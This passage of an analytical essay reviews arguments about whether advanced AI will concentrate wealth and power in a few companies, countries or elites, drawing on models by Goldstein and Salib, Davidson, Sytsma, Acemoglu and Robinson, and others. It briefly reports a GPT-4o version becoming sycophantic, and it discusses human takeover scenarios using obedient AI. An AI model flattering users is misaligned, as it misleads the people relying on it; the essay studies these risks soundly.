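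Halving every eight months is too slow, though, to support their claim that a model as good as the world's best is cheap to train six months later. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would still cost about $600 million after six months and $125 million after two years. A follower that wants to be only six months behind needs some other advantage.

The argument that competition will spread the gains rests partly on the power law that relates compute to performance. Goldstein and Salib say that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If it takes a thousand times as much, performance rises with roughly the tenth root of compute, so a competitor with half the leader's compute gets 93 per cent of the leader's performance, and one with a tenth gets 79 per cent. If that is good enough for most customers, the leader can charge monopoly prices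 only for the few things that cheaper models can't do.

A follower's model won't be good enough for some customers. Leicht points out in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that AI models may compete directly with each other in cyberattack and defence or financial trading, so how good a model has to be depends on the opponent's model. A trading firm whose model is 79 per cent as good as its rival's might make no money. Leicht also doubts that following the leaders will stay cheap, because the followers' access to chips is falling further behind the leaders'.

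Goldstein and Salib respond to the argument from user data by saying that developers have changed how they improve models. Until late 2024, progress came mostly from training on more human writing. Now the main method is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at problems with easily checked answers, such as math problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers need good problems and virtual environments for this, but they hardly need customers' conversations. Too much training on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became sycophantic. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data might matter again if models have to learn physical trades by directing people on the job.

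Reinforcement learning weakens the case for monopoly based on user data, but it may strengthen the case based on fixed costs. A developer has to pay engineers to build the training environments before it can sell anything, which adds to its fixed costs. Vipra and Korinek had already observed in 2023 that replacing human data with simulated environments and synthetic data takes more compute, which makes compute a bigger barrier to entry.

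Goldstein and Salib raise differences between products last, but the rest of their argument depends on them. If all models were interchangeable, prices would fall to the cost of running them and nobody could pay for training. But some customers prefer Claude's manner or code, others prefer ChatGPT's mathematics, and some pay for both. These preferences let several developers charge a little more than their running costs. New companies have also succeeded against established ones. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the newly invented transformer architecture, yet OpenAI and Anthropic still got ahead of it.

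Goldstein and Salib describe where this could lead by 2045. In their scenario, world output has grown by 10 per cent a year to $672 trillion, and four AI companies have automated about 6 per cent of the economy. Each takes in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds their profit margins to 1 per cent, about the same as an American grocery chain's. Each therefore makes $100 billion in profit, and their combined profits are 0.06 per cent of world output. Goldstein and Salib say only that this could happen. They also say that prices barely exceed the cost of running the models. If the 1 per cent margin also has to pay for training, each company can spend at most $100 billion a year on its next model.

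### Chips, cloud computing and the rest of the capital

In that scenario, the four companies take in $40 trillion and keep $0.4 trillion. Most of the rest pays for compute and energy, so it goes to whoever owns the chips, data centres and power stations. Competition limits what the AI companies' shareholders earn, but it doesn't move the income to workers. The CES model behind the view that owners will receive nearly everything already assumes competitive markets, and in it the capital share can still rise towards 100 per cent. Goldstein and Salib therefore have a good answer to the fear that one AI company will own the economy, but a much weaker one to the fear that owners as a class will.

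They deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, though they accept that these markets are more concentrated than the market for models and say that whoever dominates them could capture the gains. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, focus on these markets. They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They report that Nvidia had 80 to 95 per cent of the market for the graphics chips used in AI. TSMC dominated chip manufacturing, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sold the lithography machines needed for the smallest chips, at up to $200 million each. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing.

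A company that controls one of these layers can favour its own models over a competitor's, or make customers buy several of its products together. Open-weight models don't prevent this, since a user still needs chips or a cloud provider to run them. Narechania and Sitaraman want utility-style rules, such as equal access for all customers and limits on owning several layers at once. Goldstein and Salib would leave the market for models alone for now, because temporary profits give developers a reason to innovate.

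The two sides disagree less about models than it seems. After DeepSeek surprised the American companies, Sitaraman wrote in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that the model layer was "more competitive" than chips and cloud computing, though even its newer firms were "well-resourced juggernauts". Goldstein and Salib don't claim to know how long the chip companies' dominance will last, and they note that AMD, Intel and Google are trying to take business from Nvidia. Google's chips weaken Nvidia's hold on the chip market but also give Google an advantage over AI developers that have to buy or rent their chips from someone else.

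### A leader whose AI speeds up its own research

Fast following also works only if competitors can stay close to the leader. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best models uses them to build the next generation sooner. If further progress doesn't get harder too quickly, that developer keeps extending its lead until it dominates the market.

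Suppose a follower stays exactly six months behind the leader. If the leader makes one year's worth of progress each year, the follower lacks half a year's progress. But if the leader's AI speeds up its research fourfold, the same six-month delay leaves the follower two years' worth of progress behind, measured at the old pace. The follower might cheaply match everything the leader could do six months ago and still have nothing to sell to a customer who needs the latest model. If only the leader's research speeds up, the delay grows as well.

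A company that sells access to its best model also speeds up its competitors' research. Using AI to speed up AI research therefore puts the leader further ahead only to the extent that its internal models are better than those it sells, or that it has more compute to run them on. For this reason, Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring leading developers to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their most capable tools, subject to safety. Goldstein and Salib don't discuss this feedback loop. Their evidence comes from years in which people did most of the research, so it doesn't show whether following the leader will stay cheap once AI does most of it.

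### Paying for work because a person does it

Even if AI companies keep competing, workers still need something to sell. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery that people want other people, and will pay for some work simply because a human does it. He expects listeners to keep preferring podcasts by real people, with their mistakes and hesitations. He thinks a flood of good AI art will make human art more valuable because of who made it, and that nobody will impress a partner with perfect goods from a robot. Trammell and Patel worry that people will resent the rich even when their own needs are met. Thompson replies that if human jealousy survives in a world of abundance, the desire for human company should too.

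His historical evidence shows that new kinds of work can appear, which is encouraging, but it is little help in predicting how much people will pay for a person to do work that a machine could do equally well. In 1810, 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture, and two centuries later 1 per cent did. People moved into jobs that nobody had imagined and that paid much better. But factories and offices hired them because the work couldn't be done without them, and very few customers cared whether a person had done it.

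The size of that demand makes a large difference. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. Machines then take over every job except those that customers want a person to do, and output rises to 1,000. Everyone spends a fifth of their money on human work, all of which goes to the workers. Workers now receive 200 and owners 800. The labour share has fallen from 60 to 20 per cent, but workers' pay has more than tripled. If output had only doubled, workers would have received 40, a third less than before.

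As long as people spend a fifth of their money on human services, the labour share can't fall below 20 per cent, however many machines they build. Human hours are limited, unlike machine-made goods, so the price of an hour's work keeps rising with total spending. But if Trammell is right that spending on human services will be negligible, that share will fall. If it fell to 2 per cent while output rose to 1,000, workers would receive 20.

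This calculation assumes that owners spend everything they receive. Trammell and Patel expect most wealth to end up with people who save a great deal, and money that an owner invests in robots built by robots doesn't pay any singers. Suppose workers spend all their pay and owners spend a fraction s of their income and invest the rest. If a fifth of all consumption goes to human work, the labour share L is

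L = 0.2 × [L + s(1 − L)], which gives L = s/(4 + s)

| Fraction of their income that owners spend | Labour share |
| --- | --- |
| All | 20% |
| Half | 11% |
| A tenth | 2.4% |

If owners spend a tenth of their income, output has to rise almost 25-fold before workers receive the 60 they started with. So the labour share could still fall close to zero even if Thompson is right about human preferences. A tax on owners that pays for a basic income would also raise the demand for human work, because the recipients would spend more of the money than the owners would.

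### Who would earn the fifth

The fifth might go to very few people. Thompson's favourite example is podcasting, where one person can reach a huge audience because another copy costs nothing to distribute. Suppose a country has 100 million workers and spends $10 trillion a year on human work. Equal shares would be $100,000 each. If half the money goes to 10,000 stars, they earn $500 million each and everyone else earns about $50,000. Care, teaching and live music in small rooms would spread the money much more widely, because one person can serve only a few others at a time.

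The people who lose their jobs may also not be the ones customers want. A translator valued for her accuracy doesn't automatically become a popular host or a good nurse. And most of workers' pay would come from owners, so it would depend on what rich people like. In the example in which output rises to 1,000 and everyone spends all their income, workers buy services worth 40 from each other and owners buy the other 160.

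Thompson also questions whether it matters who owns the machines if they can supply everyone with everything they want. He expects ideas about property to change considerably as abundance grows. These replies depend on owners sharing what the machines produce with everyone, or on governments making them do so.

### Countries outside the AI economy

Anton Leicht's essay is about people outside the United States. For the sake of argument, he accepts that AI will keep improving and that American developers will receive most of the gains. He still thinks Americans are fairly well protected from becoming a permanent underclass, because voters have power over a government that can tax the developers, take them over or restrict automation. The other 193 countries, by his count, have no frontier developer to tax or regulate.

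Suppose a translator in Ohio and a translator in Manila both lose their clients to the same AI model. The American can vote for a government that taxes the AI company and pays her an income. The Filipino can vote too, but most of the profits, chips and data centres are outside her government's jurisdiction.

Competition can make taxes less useful even in the United States. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario, the four companies' profits come to $400 billion. If all four were American and the government took half, it would have less than $600 a year for each of 350 million Americans. To raise more, it would have to tax the other owners of capital or the customers who get the cheap services.

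The same competition is good for foreign customers, who pay low prices even though they can't vote in the developers' home countries. For countries without a frontier developer, cheap models from several suppliers may therefore be better protection than any promise of redistribution, provided the suppliers will sell to them. Leicht reports that when Anthropic announced a limited release of its Mythos model in April 2026, the first list of recipients included nobody outside the United States. The US government then objected when the company wanted to give more users access, and by late May a few American firms had a two-month head start. He expects more such restrictions, because developers want to prevent copying and misuse and may not have enough compute for everyone. He also thinks Chinese firms may be giving up open release, which would remove the most obvious alternative.

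In Leicht's view, these countries could keep growing at their usual pace and live better than they do now, while their machines and suits bought a smaller and smaller part of what the leading economies produce. If two economies start out the same size and grow by 2 and 10 per cent a year, the slower one is 22 per cent as large as the other after 20 years. Leicht thinks countries in this position would also have little military or industrial power and be subject to the wishes of those that had it.

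He advises countries to sell things that the AI economy needs and can't easily make. The Netherlands has ASML's machines, South Korea has memory chips and Taiwan has chip factories. Germany, Italy and Japan have manufacturing skills that robot makers could use. Countries with land and electricity can host American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the models that run there. He admits that none of these advantages is permanent. Many poorer countries also have no such assets.

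If Thompson is right, poorer countries would also have something to sell, since foreigners may keep paying for holidays and handmade goods. But most of the work that people want a person to do must be done where the customer is. A nurse in Lagos, for example, needs a US visa to earn any of what Americans spend on human care.

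## The view that one country or company could outgrow all others

Leicht worries that countries outside the AI economy will keep falling further behind. Slower countries can often catch up by buying or copying whatever made the faster ones grow, so people who expect one country or company to outgrow all others have to explain why the rest wouldn't catch up this way with AI. They argue that a lead in AI could help its holder get further ahead.

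### A lead of a few months

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered what would happen if one project built a superintelligent machine a few months before anyone else. If the machine could keep improving itself, even a short delay would leave rival projects with much weaker systems. He thought this lead could give the project a decisive strategic advantage, since it might have time to stop every rival and establish a singleton.

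In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000, largely because the coalition had better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft. But the coalition only drove one army out of Kuwait. To dominate the world, it would have had to beat every other army too, including those with nuclear weapons.

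Daniel Kokotajlo sets out a common objection to Bostrom in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), an essay published by the research group AI Impacts. The objection is that sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Other projects would be only slightly behind, and they could trade, steal technology and form coalitions against the leader. Kokotajlo thinks gradual progress could still give somebody a decisive lead.

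In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought describes how a leading country could grow until it produces more than 99 per cent of the world's output, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He calls the essay speculative and sets aside the possibility that rivals would use force to stop the leader.

### How a fixed lead becomes a growing one

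Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one. If both grow by 3 per cent a year for a century, each becomes about 19 times its current size, and the ratio is still about eight.

Davidson expects growth to become superexponential once artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, by which he means AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend part of its output on chips and robots, which would serve as additional workers. They would produce more output, which would pay for still more chips and robots. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

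His formula for an economy that starts with output Y₀ is

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. If k is 1, the leader starts with an output of 1/10 and the follower starts with 1/11, the formula becomes

Leader: 1/(10 − t)

Follower: 1/(11 − t)

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's share of the total |
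| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 67% |
| 9.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 | 92% |
| 9.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 | 99% |

The follower is always exactly one year behind, and its output grows tenfold in the first 9.9 years. But the leader grows so much in the last of those years that the one-year lag leaves the follower with one-eleventh of the leader's output.

The formula gives the leader infinite output at year 10, which is impossible, and it stops being physically realistic well before then. The leader's output doubles each time the number of years left until year 10 halves, so the next doubling takes 18 days at year 9.9 and less than two days at year 9.99. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma's 2026 report for the American research organisation RAND, puts construction times at 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre and 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip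 factory. The leader's doubling time falls to 2.5 years at year 5, when the ratio is still only 1.2. For the ratio to reach 11, AI would also have to make construction much faster.

Suppose instead that growth speeds up until it reaches some maximum rate, and that the follower reaches that rate a year after the leader. From then on, both grow at the same rate, and the ratio of their sizes stays fixed at the factor by which an economy can grow in one year at the maximum rate.

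| Shortest possible doubling time | Final ratio if the follower is one year behind |
| --- | --- |
| 2 years | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 2 |
| 6 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 4,096 |

Davidson thinks that at the limit of technology, physical infrastructure could double in weeks. But he estimates that soon after AGI each doubling would take about a year, and at that speed a one-year lead would make the leader only twice as large as the follower.

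### More than half of the world economy

The formula assumes that countries do not trade with each other. Countries that trade can supply each other with what they need to grow, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. Davidson points out that if the United States had 25 per cent of world output and refused to trade, the countries producing the other 75 per cent could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country therefore has to start with more than half of world output.

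He thinks the United States could pass half of world output if it leads in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. China could also pass half if it leads, especially if superintelligence requires a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

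A bare majority gives a bloc little advantage unless growth becomes extremely fast. If a bloc with 51 per cent of output is on course, in 10 years, to reach the point where the formula gives infinite output, a bloc with 49 per cent will reach it about five months later. The larger bloc ends up with 57 per cent of output if growth is capped at one doubling a year, and 97 per cent if it is capped at one doubling a month.

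The leader would also have to manage without foreign suppliers. No country can make advanced chips alone, and to replace ASML's chipmaking machines, the United States would have to rediscover what the company knows. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. If the United States had more than half of world output before, it would still have more than half afterwards.

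That is true only if everyone loses the same proportion of their output. If the leader has 60 per cent of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while everyone else loses half of theirs, the two sides end up the same size. Davidson thinks the leader would more plausibly reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to leave in order to negotiate better terms. He also thinks a country might accept a temporary loss if its output was doubling every year or every week, because it would recover quickly.

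### Copying the leader

Davidson is least sure about diffusion. Followers can adopt technology without having to discover it themselves, as China and Japan did in the twentieth century, and AI developers copy each other too. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computation to answer a question. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. A country can also train its own models on the output of any model it can buy access to, and take apart any chip or robot it obtains.

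The leading country's companies would probably help spread the technology. Suppose American firms have AI that can design a new robot, but most of the world's factories and factory workers are elsewhere. An American firm sells its services to a German manufacturer, whose workers follow the AI's instructions to build the robot with their existing machines. If several American firms compete for the contract, most of the gain may go to the manufacturer. The first robots would be in Germany, where they could build more.

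The American government could ban such sales. But it would give up income now for a larger share of world output later, and its companies could lose the business to Chinese competitors. Many Americans would also object to making everyone, including themselves, poorer to dominate other democracies.

Davidson therefore concludes that one country or bloc could outgrow the rest if it has more than half of world output, accepts short-term losses, is well coordinated internally, and tries hard to stop its technology from spreading. He sees two ways this could happen. A small group could seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI systems to run its government and economy. Alternatively, the United States and its allies could extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a bloc led by China could do the same to the American-led bloc.

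The members of an alliance that outgrew the rest of the world might worry that some of them would then outgrow the others. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can form a new bloc and outgrow the remaining 25. People who expect this may refuse to join the first bloc. He thinks a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

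### Claiming resources in space

Davidson's other argument doesn't require growth to keep speeding up. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured the rest and had enough raw materials could increase its output about a billionfold. A country with a temporary lead could use it to claim the high seas, patents and, above all, the resources of the solar system, which nobody owns yet.

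This wouldn't necessarily increase the leader's share. A country with 60 per cent of world output might be able to claim only 60 per cent of the solar system, especially if other countries saw what was at stake. Davidson thinks the first country to arrive could plausibly take nearly everything, but he leaves the question open.

Even dividing resources in space in proportion to output could make a lead permanent. Suppose a country with better technology produces 90 per cent of world output. Eventually it reaches the limits of technology, and the others catch up. The two sides would then have equal output if they had equal resources. But if the leader claimed 90 per cent of the solar system while it was ahead, it keeps that share after everyone has the same technology.

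### Can a company do it?

A company would have to grow much more than a country to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson considers this unlikely but "strikingly plausible". In his scenario, the company first automates AI research before its rivals and uses the temporary lead to buy most of the world's AI chips, win favourable regulation or sabotage its competitors. That gives it nearly all the world's mental labour, but it still needs factories, robots and power stations.

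The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, far more than any company could buy. Davidson generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with $512 trillion, more than everyone else has now. But if its capital takes a year to double, as he originally estimated for the period just after AGI, it ends up with only $1.7 trillion. He later wrote that faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought, because by this stage AI might already have greatly improved its own software.

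A company is easier to coordinate than a country and could refuse sales that would help its competitors. But it would have to keep its government from intervening while it built enough industry to threaten that government.

### An organisation without disagreements

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Wei Dai, 2019) gives another reason to expect very large organisations. Merging companies can be efficient even when each already has a monopoly. Suppose one monopolist makes batteries and another makes cars, each car needs one battery, and production costs nothing. The number of buyers is 100 minus the price of a car. The battery maker charges 50, the car maker adds its own profit and charges 75, and 25 people buy a car. If the two merge, the merged company charges 50 and sells 50 cars. The merger lowers the price for buyers and raises total profit from 1,875 to 2,500.

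Companies eventually stop merging because large groups of people are hard to manage. Employees have their own aims, so managers have to monitor them, and departments hide information from each other. According to Dai, the costs of these problems rise faster than the number of people. If all the workers were AIs that wanted what the chief executive wanted, most of these costs would disappear. He suggests that some countries might therefore put their whole economy under a single AI and outcompete countries that refused.

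Putting one AI system in charge of everything in a country produces a single winner only if that country also has much better AI than everyone else. Suppose four equal countries have similar AI, and putting one system in charge raises a country's output by 50 per cent. If all four do it, each still has a quarter of world output. If only one does it, its share rises to a third, which is a large one-time gain that doesn't compound.

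Using one AI everywhere could also let a single fault stop every factory at once, and a country might come up with fewer new ideas if one system made all the plans. But Dai's mechanism would make Davidson's conditions easier to meet, because a government that ran its economy through obedient AIs wouldn't have to persuade its own companies to give up foreign sales.

### When a head start lasts

Sytsma uses a mathematical model to work out when an early lead in AGI disappears and when it grows by itself. He calls the second outcome a decisive economic advantage, meaning that the follower can't restore the balance soon enough to matter strategically, whatever policies it adopts. He leaves open whether the leader could turn this advantage into political or military control.

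His model has two economies, a leader and a follower. It measures the gap between them in the quality of their AI (Δx), in how widely they use it (Δz) and in the hardware they have to run it on (Δh), all in logarithms. When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, the gaps in quality and use change each year by

Change in Δx = λₓΔx + βΔz

Change in Δz = ρΔx + λ_zΔz

λₓ measures how the quality gap changes on its own. It is negative if copying closes the gap, and positive if better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it. λ_z is the equivalent for the gap in use, and Sytsma always makes it negative, so that gap tends to close. The other two numbers measure feedback. β is how much a developer learns from wider use, and ρ is how much use grows when AI improves.

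Suppose both gaps are equal and each would shrink by 20 per cent a year by itself. If β and ρ are 0.1, each gap also gains 10 per cent from the other, so both shrink by 10 per cent a year and the lead fades. If β and ρ are 0.3, both grow by 10 per cent a year. In general, when λₓ is negative, the lead grows if

βρ > λₓλ_z

If λₓ is positive, the lead always grows in this version of the model.

A hardware shortage limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but it can also protect the lead. The leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it use more AI, learn from that use and earn still more. The follower can't afford to keep up. Slow investment delays this process but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

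Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with numbers drawn at random from wide ranges, and gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. The lead eventually faded in about a fifth of the simulations. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. That share ranged from 39 per cent, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62 per cent, with a two-year head start and fast investment. In the remaining simulations the gap was growing, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average about 30 per cent higher.

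The share of runs that end in extreme dominance depends on the range Sytsma chose for λₓ, so it shouldn't be read as a 50 per cent chance of that outcome. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five eighths of the runs, or roughly 2,500. Of those, 1,942 (78 per cent) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5 per cent). The outcome depends almost entirely on whether better AI widens the quality gap faster than copying closes it, which the model can't determine.

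The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes the leader's software improve four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of its technology, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives copying. The last assumption is about diffusion, the factor Davidson is least sure about.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest version of a policy denying the leader chips, supplies and infrastructure prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the extreme cases with a negative λₓ, but in only 12 per cent of those with a positive λₓ. Acting earlier helped in both groups. A milder policy, keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, was much less effective.

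The simulated gaps are in income per person. A country with a quarter of its rival's population and 100 times the income per person would have an economy 25 times as large. Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely and reliably does what its operators want. He doesn't model trade between the two economies or the formation of alliances. He notes that if copying became easier as the gap grew, the gap would eventually stop widening, though it could still be very large.

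### How fast copying would have to be

Both sides often appeal to history, but in past examples of catching up, the leader was growing slowly. A country 20 years behind a leading economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is still about two thirds as large, but if the leading economy doubles every year, the same lag leaves the country about a million times smaller. To show that the spread of technology will prevent a single winner, sceptics need evidence that AI will speed up copying about as much as it speeds up growth. If a follower can always copy the leader in the time it takes the leader's output to double, the leader never becomes more than twice as large, however fast both grow.

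Those who expect a single winner have to show that rivals will still be slow to copy the leader once growth becomes fast. They also have to show that the leader's factories, mines and power stations could double in months, because evidence that AI improves its own software wouldn't be enough. Finally, they have to show that the leader could keep its most useful technology at home even though its own companies would have every reason to sell it.

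## The view that people who are not needed will lose political power

A country that outgrew all others could still be a democracy, and its citizens could vote themselves a share of what its machines produced. Some writers doubt that voting would still give citizens much power by then. They think that rulers share power with ordinary people because rulers need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that AI could end this need in every country, whether or not one gets far ahead.

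### When revolt pays

The best-known model of how rulers come to share power comes from *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They divide a country into a rich elite and a poorer majority. The elite runs the government and the army. The majority has no formal power, but when it manages to organise, it can threaten to take over. The rulers in the model are rich because wealth and power usually go together. As the chapter *Our Argument* explains, rich people can buy power, for example by bribing the army, and people who gain power in other ways can use it to get rich.

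Let θ be the share of the country's income that goes to the rich, and μ the share of income that a revolt would destroy. The majority receives 1 − θ of the income if it does nothing, and 1 − μ if it revolts and divides up what is left. Revolt therefore pays if

θ > μ

Suppose 10 rich people earn $400 between them and 90 other people earn $600. If the 90 revolt and take all the income that is left, a revolt that destroys 30 per cent of income leaves them with $700, so they are better off. If it destroys half, they end up with $500 and are worse off.

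Each of the 90 would still rather stay at home and let the others take the risk, since a successful revolt benefits even those who took no part. Revolutionary movements overcome this by appealing to ideology or rewarding those who take part. In Vietnam, the communists gave peasants their own land in return for cooperation, although they favoured collective farms. Acemoglu and Robinson loosely count the difficulty of organising as part of μ. They also stress that people seldom stay organised for long, which makes the elite's promises hard to believe.

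Suppose the elite offers to tax all incomes at 50 per cent and pay the money back in 100 equal shares. The 90 would then have $750, more than they would get by revolting. But the elite can cancel the tax once the threat of revolt has passed. If the 90 think there is an even chance of this, the offer is worth only $675 to them, and they revolt. The elite can make the offer credible by giving the 90 the vote, which lets them keep the tax in place themselves.

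The rich could instead use force. Under the tax, they would keep $250 of their $400. If repression costs them a fifth of their income, they keep $320 and prefer to repress. If it costs half, they keep $200 and prefer to give people the vote.

Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that countries become democratic only at moderate levels of inequality. In a fairly equal country, such as Singapore, people have little to gain from a revolt. In a very unequal one, voters would take so much from the rich that the rich would rather fight than accept democracy, as they did for most of the twentieth century in El Salvador and Paraguay.

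The revolutions of 1848 fit the theory quite well. According to Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015), democratic reforms followed in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands after revolutions in France and parts of Germany. Rulers may have feared revolution in their own countries, although news of a revolution also spreads democratic ideas. In his lecture slides *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2024), Acemoglu says only that some evidence is consistent with the theory and that much remains to be done.

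### More to win, and a harder fight

Suppose machines raise the country's income tenfold, to $10,000, and the rich receive 90 per cent of it. The other 90 people now have $1,000, which is more than they had before. But a revolt that destroyed 80 per cent of income would leave them with $2,000. The condition depends on shares of income, so a higher standard of living doesn't remove the reason to revolt.

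| | Before automation | After automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income of the 10 rich people | $400 | $9,000 |
| Income of the other 90 | $600 | $1,000 |
| Revolt pays if it destroys less than | 40% of income | 90% of income |
| With a 50% tax, the rich prefer repression if it costs them less than | 37.5% of their income | 44% of their income |

Automation also makes it harder to revolt, because workers can't stop a factory that runs without them. If the owners can lock or disable their machines remotely, the winners of a revolt may gain very little, which pushes μ towards 1. Automation could make repression easier too, because machines that obeyed their commanders wouldn't side with demonstrators, as Romania's army did when the government used it against them in December 1989.

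The model doesn't show whether the greater potential gain outweighs the greater difficulty of fighting for it, because that depends on how much automation changes μ and the cost of repression. But it suggests that people could become much angrier about their position and less able to change it.

If capital is as easy to move abroad as Trammell and Patel expect, the rich have less to fear from elections. Acemoglu and Robinson find that elites resist democracy more when their property is easy to tax, so owners of mobile capital might tolerate a parliament that can't take much from them. But such a parliament might not satisfy the majority, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite turns to repression if even democracy would redistribute too little to prevent a revolt.

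Trammell and Patel reply that political power can come from the ability to disrupt as well as from being useful. The condition for revolt supports them, since it doesn't depend on whether people work. Pensioners, for example, have a lot of political influence in many democracies although most no longer work. But they live among workers who expect to retire one day, and their children serve in the police and the army. If nobody worked and machines did the policing, people would need some other way to cause disruption. They might block roads or cut power lines to data centres, as long as the owners hadn't moved the data centres out of reach.

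### Democracy as a passing phase

For most of recorded history, dictatorship was the normal form of government. Some small Greek states came close to democracy for a couple of hundred years, but such states tended to become less democratic as they grew or came under the influence of larger ones. Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, suggests that industrialisation helped democracy spread and that automation could reverse this. Elites would have less reason to accept democracy once labour was worth less, while poorer people would demand more radical redistribution. He thinks dictatorship will more likely than not become the norm again. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, also argues that modern democracies depend on unusual conditions that may not last.

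Even if Garfinkel is right about why democracy spread, abolishing it may be harder than refusing to introduce it. Voters in an established democracy already have formal power, and parties and courts to defend it. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the end of democracy as a separate problem, in which the elite has to organise a coup while it has the chance. High inequality gives the elite a stronger motive for a coup but not the means to carry it out.

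### Lessons from oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI to oil. A government that lives on oil revenue doesn't need productive taxpayers, so it has less reason to educate people or ask them what they want. Drago and Laine expect states and companies that earn their money from AI to neglect people in the same way. Companies would first stop hiring junior staff and then lay off the people above them, level by level. Once people could no longer get ahead by working, whoever held power at the time could keep it.

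In an earlier essay with the same title, Drago predicts that the outcome will be fixed one to five years after the arrival of widely available AI that does most work better and more cheaply than people. Americans might vote in only one presidential election during that time. Such a short period is hard to reconcile with the history of oil states, where rulers and institutions have had decades to adapt to oil revenue.

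The comparison relies on the "resource curse", a term Richard Auty introduced in 1993 for the tendency of resource-rich countries to do worse in the long run. Krugman calls the idea "familiar though controversial". Its political version, in which oil keeps dictators in power, also has exceptions. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that the United States and Canada became industrial powers partly through resource revenues and remained democratic, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. They consider whether the curse might apply only to certain places, or only to the period after oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s.

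Norway is the most encouraging example. It was already a democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it has since put much of the revenue into a public fund. A country with strong institutions could perhaps do the same with income from AI. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, and their government still needed teachers, engineers and soldiers. Norway's democracy has therefore survived a large source of income that requires few workers, but it hasn't been tested in an economy where no source of income requires them.

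### Losing power slowly

In the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes three ways for a small group to gain power: using AI to seize an institution, becoming rich enough to influence or bypass it, and making it harder for other people to understand what is happening. She worries most about combinations of them. For example, a company that has grown rich from AI can pay for influence over a ministry, which can then give the company contracts and keep its activities secret. Voters then have less information to help them oppose the next deal.

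Hadshar told Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that labour is special because nobody can take it away from the person who has it. A government can imprison a worker, but it can't give her skills to somebody else. The need for other people's labour also limits what a powerful person can do. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. People have to be willing to do the work, and organisations that big are hard to coordinate. With enough computing power, a rich person could copy AI workers as needed, turning money into work much faster than is now possible.

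Qureshi objected that people who had fought for the vote would never let anyone take it away. Hadshar agreed that she didn't expect people to lose the vote in a country like the United States. In her scenario, elections continue, but biased AI systems from large technology companies help the parties choose their candidates. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the most generous benefits. Voters are getting richer and don't complain. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

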